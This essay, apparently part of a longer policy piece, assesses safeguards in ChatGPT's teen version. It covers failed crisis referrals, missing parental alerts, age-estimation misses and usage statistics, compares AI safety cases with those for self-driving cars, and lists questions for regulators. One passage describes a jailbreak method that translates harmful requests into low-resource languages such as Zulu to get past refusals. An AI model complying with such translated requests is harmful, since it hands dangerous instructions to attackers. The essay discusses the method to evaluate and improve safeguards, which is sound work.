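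The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 test prompts and rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it retains editorial control. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe types of harm. Other safeguards held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, while some got worse.

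The 95% threshold is close to a group condition for a safety case. It applies only to minors, and a good result on one severe harm can't make up for a bad result on another. But like a miss rate, it measures test errors, not injuries.

The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent's account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that linked accounts can take hours to become fully active and that most of the tests had probably finished before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert.

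The dispute matters because the sample is small. Twelve independent accounts without an alert would show, with 95% confidence, that alerts reach parents in fewer than about 22% of such cases. If only three had been linked for long enough, the upper limit would be 63%, which is weak evidence. OpenAI could settle the dispute by letting the testers repeat the tests on accounts that both sides agree are active. But a delay of several hours would be a weakness in a safeguard for emergencies.

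These protections also depend on the software recognising that a user is a teenager. The institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. A child the software mistakes for an adult is in much the same position as a child a car's detector misses. An age estimator's miss rate would be the share of minors it treats as adults, and a company should report it alongside the results for the teenagers it recognises.

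OpenAI relies heavily on an average to describe how much teenagers use ChatGPT, which it puts at under 15 minutes a day. It also says that under 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 2% of teenagers did this on a given day, they would contribute at least 3.6 minutes to the daily average, or about a quarter of it. The average is reassuring about a typical teenager, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the heaviest users, who may well need the most protection. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

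### Safeguards in other languages

Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figures don't describe current chatbots, but they show that a safeguard can look nearly perfect in English and still fail most of the time when someone tries several other languages.

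This weakness can harm two groups of people. A criminal with translation software can use Zulu to get dangerous instructions, and the victims could live anywhere. A Zulu speaker in crisis may also get a worse answer than an English speaker would. Tests for misuse would reveal the first problem but could easily miss the second, because the Zulu speaker isn't trying to get round the safeguards. More than 170 clinicians, from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, helped with OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations. Their involvement should help, but confirming that it did requires testing in each language.

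### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The comparison works best when harms are frequent enough to count, somebody can measure exposure, and the people harmed fall into recognisable groups. It also helps to know what would have happened without the system.

| System | Can we count the harm? | Can we measure exposure? | What is the baseline? | Does a breakdown by group help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
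| Driverless cars | Injuries, yes; deaths, barely | Yes, though seldom by group | Human drivers | Yes |
| Software that reads scans | Yes, through later diagnoses | Yes, in patients | Doctors working without it | Yes |
| Chatbots used by people in crisis | Poor responses, yes; injuries, with difficulty | The company can estimate it | Unclear | Yes for safeguards, less so for injuries |
| Models that could help to make weapons | No, because the events are too rare | Hardly | Expert judgement of the risk without the model | Little |

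The biggest difficulty with chatbots is the missing baseline, because someone who confides in ChatGPT might otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend, searched the web or told nobody. The Australian Psychological Society's article mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court can investigate such a case, but nobody can calculate a rate from it. A gradual launch could provide better evidence. OpenAI introduced the teenage version in stages, so researchers could in principle have compared teenagers who had it with similar teenagers who did not yet have it.

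A regulator can still apply some tests of acceptability without a baseline. It can't check whether a chatbot leaves any group worse off, but it can set a minimum standard for how the chatbot responds to a suicidal 14-year-old.

Separate risk figures for each group are much less useful for the worst catastrophes. If a disaster would be equally likely to kill anyone, every group's risk equals the overall risk, so a limit on the overall risk protects each group. In a real catastrophe, the risk may differ between groups. Anthropic compares the damage that a novel weapon could do with that of COVID-19, which was far deadlier for old people than for children. Knowing who is most vulnerable would help a government decide whom to vaccinate first, but it would rarely change the decision about the model, because a substantial chance of another such pandemic would be unacceptable whatever the victims'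 ages.

A company also can't measure catastrophic risks by waiting to count catastrophes, the way it could test a car by driving another 200 million miles. It has to act on capabilities instead, so the policies' reliance on capability thresholds makes sense for the risks they cover. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass on those thresholds as evidence about everyday harms.

One practice from these policies would improve safety cases for cars. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. Under the same rule, a car company with too little data on wheelchair users would assume that its car detects them badly and make it slow down where they are likely to be until the company had better evidence.

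### Questions for whoever approves a system

These questions would suit a regulator, a hospital that buys diagnostic software, or a school that offers its pupils a chatbot. Some restate what existing policies or tests cover. The others are inferences from the road case, and no AI regulator has tested them as a set.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What risk did the company decide to accept, and did it decide before seeing the results? | The EU code, Samwald and colleagues |
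| What discovery would make the company withdraw its claim that the risk is acceptable? | The EU code, which requires companies to describe such conditions |
| Who was harmed in each serious incident? | The EU code's rules on incident reports |
| Do the safeguards still work in the finished product after the latest change? | The before-and-after tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Which groups could face a much higher risk than the average user, and what is the failure rate for each? | Inferred from the road case; the FDA's draft guidance asks for similar results in medicine |
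| How many people does a small percentage represent? | Inferred from the road case and OpenAI's estimates |
| How often does a safeguard fail to recognise the people it is meant to protect? | Inferred from missed pedestrians; the institute's test of age estimates points to the same problem |
| Is the system acceptable in itself, or only compared with worse products? | Inferred from the debate over human baselines |
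| If nobody knows the risk to a group, what will the company do until it finds out? | Inferred from the road case, with a precedent in OpenAI's treatment of capabilities it can't rule out |

A chatbot company often can't tell from live conversations how its errors fall on different groups, because it doesn't know its users' ages or medical histories, and collecting that data would create privacy risks. But testers can write realistic conversations for a 14-year-old, a person with psychosis or a Zulu speaker, much as engineers use child-sized dummies on a test track. The company would still need to monitor real use, because people in distress don't follow a tester's script. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A company that plans to find problems after release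 should have to show that it has enough people to read what its software flags, and that they can act in time.
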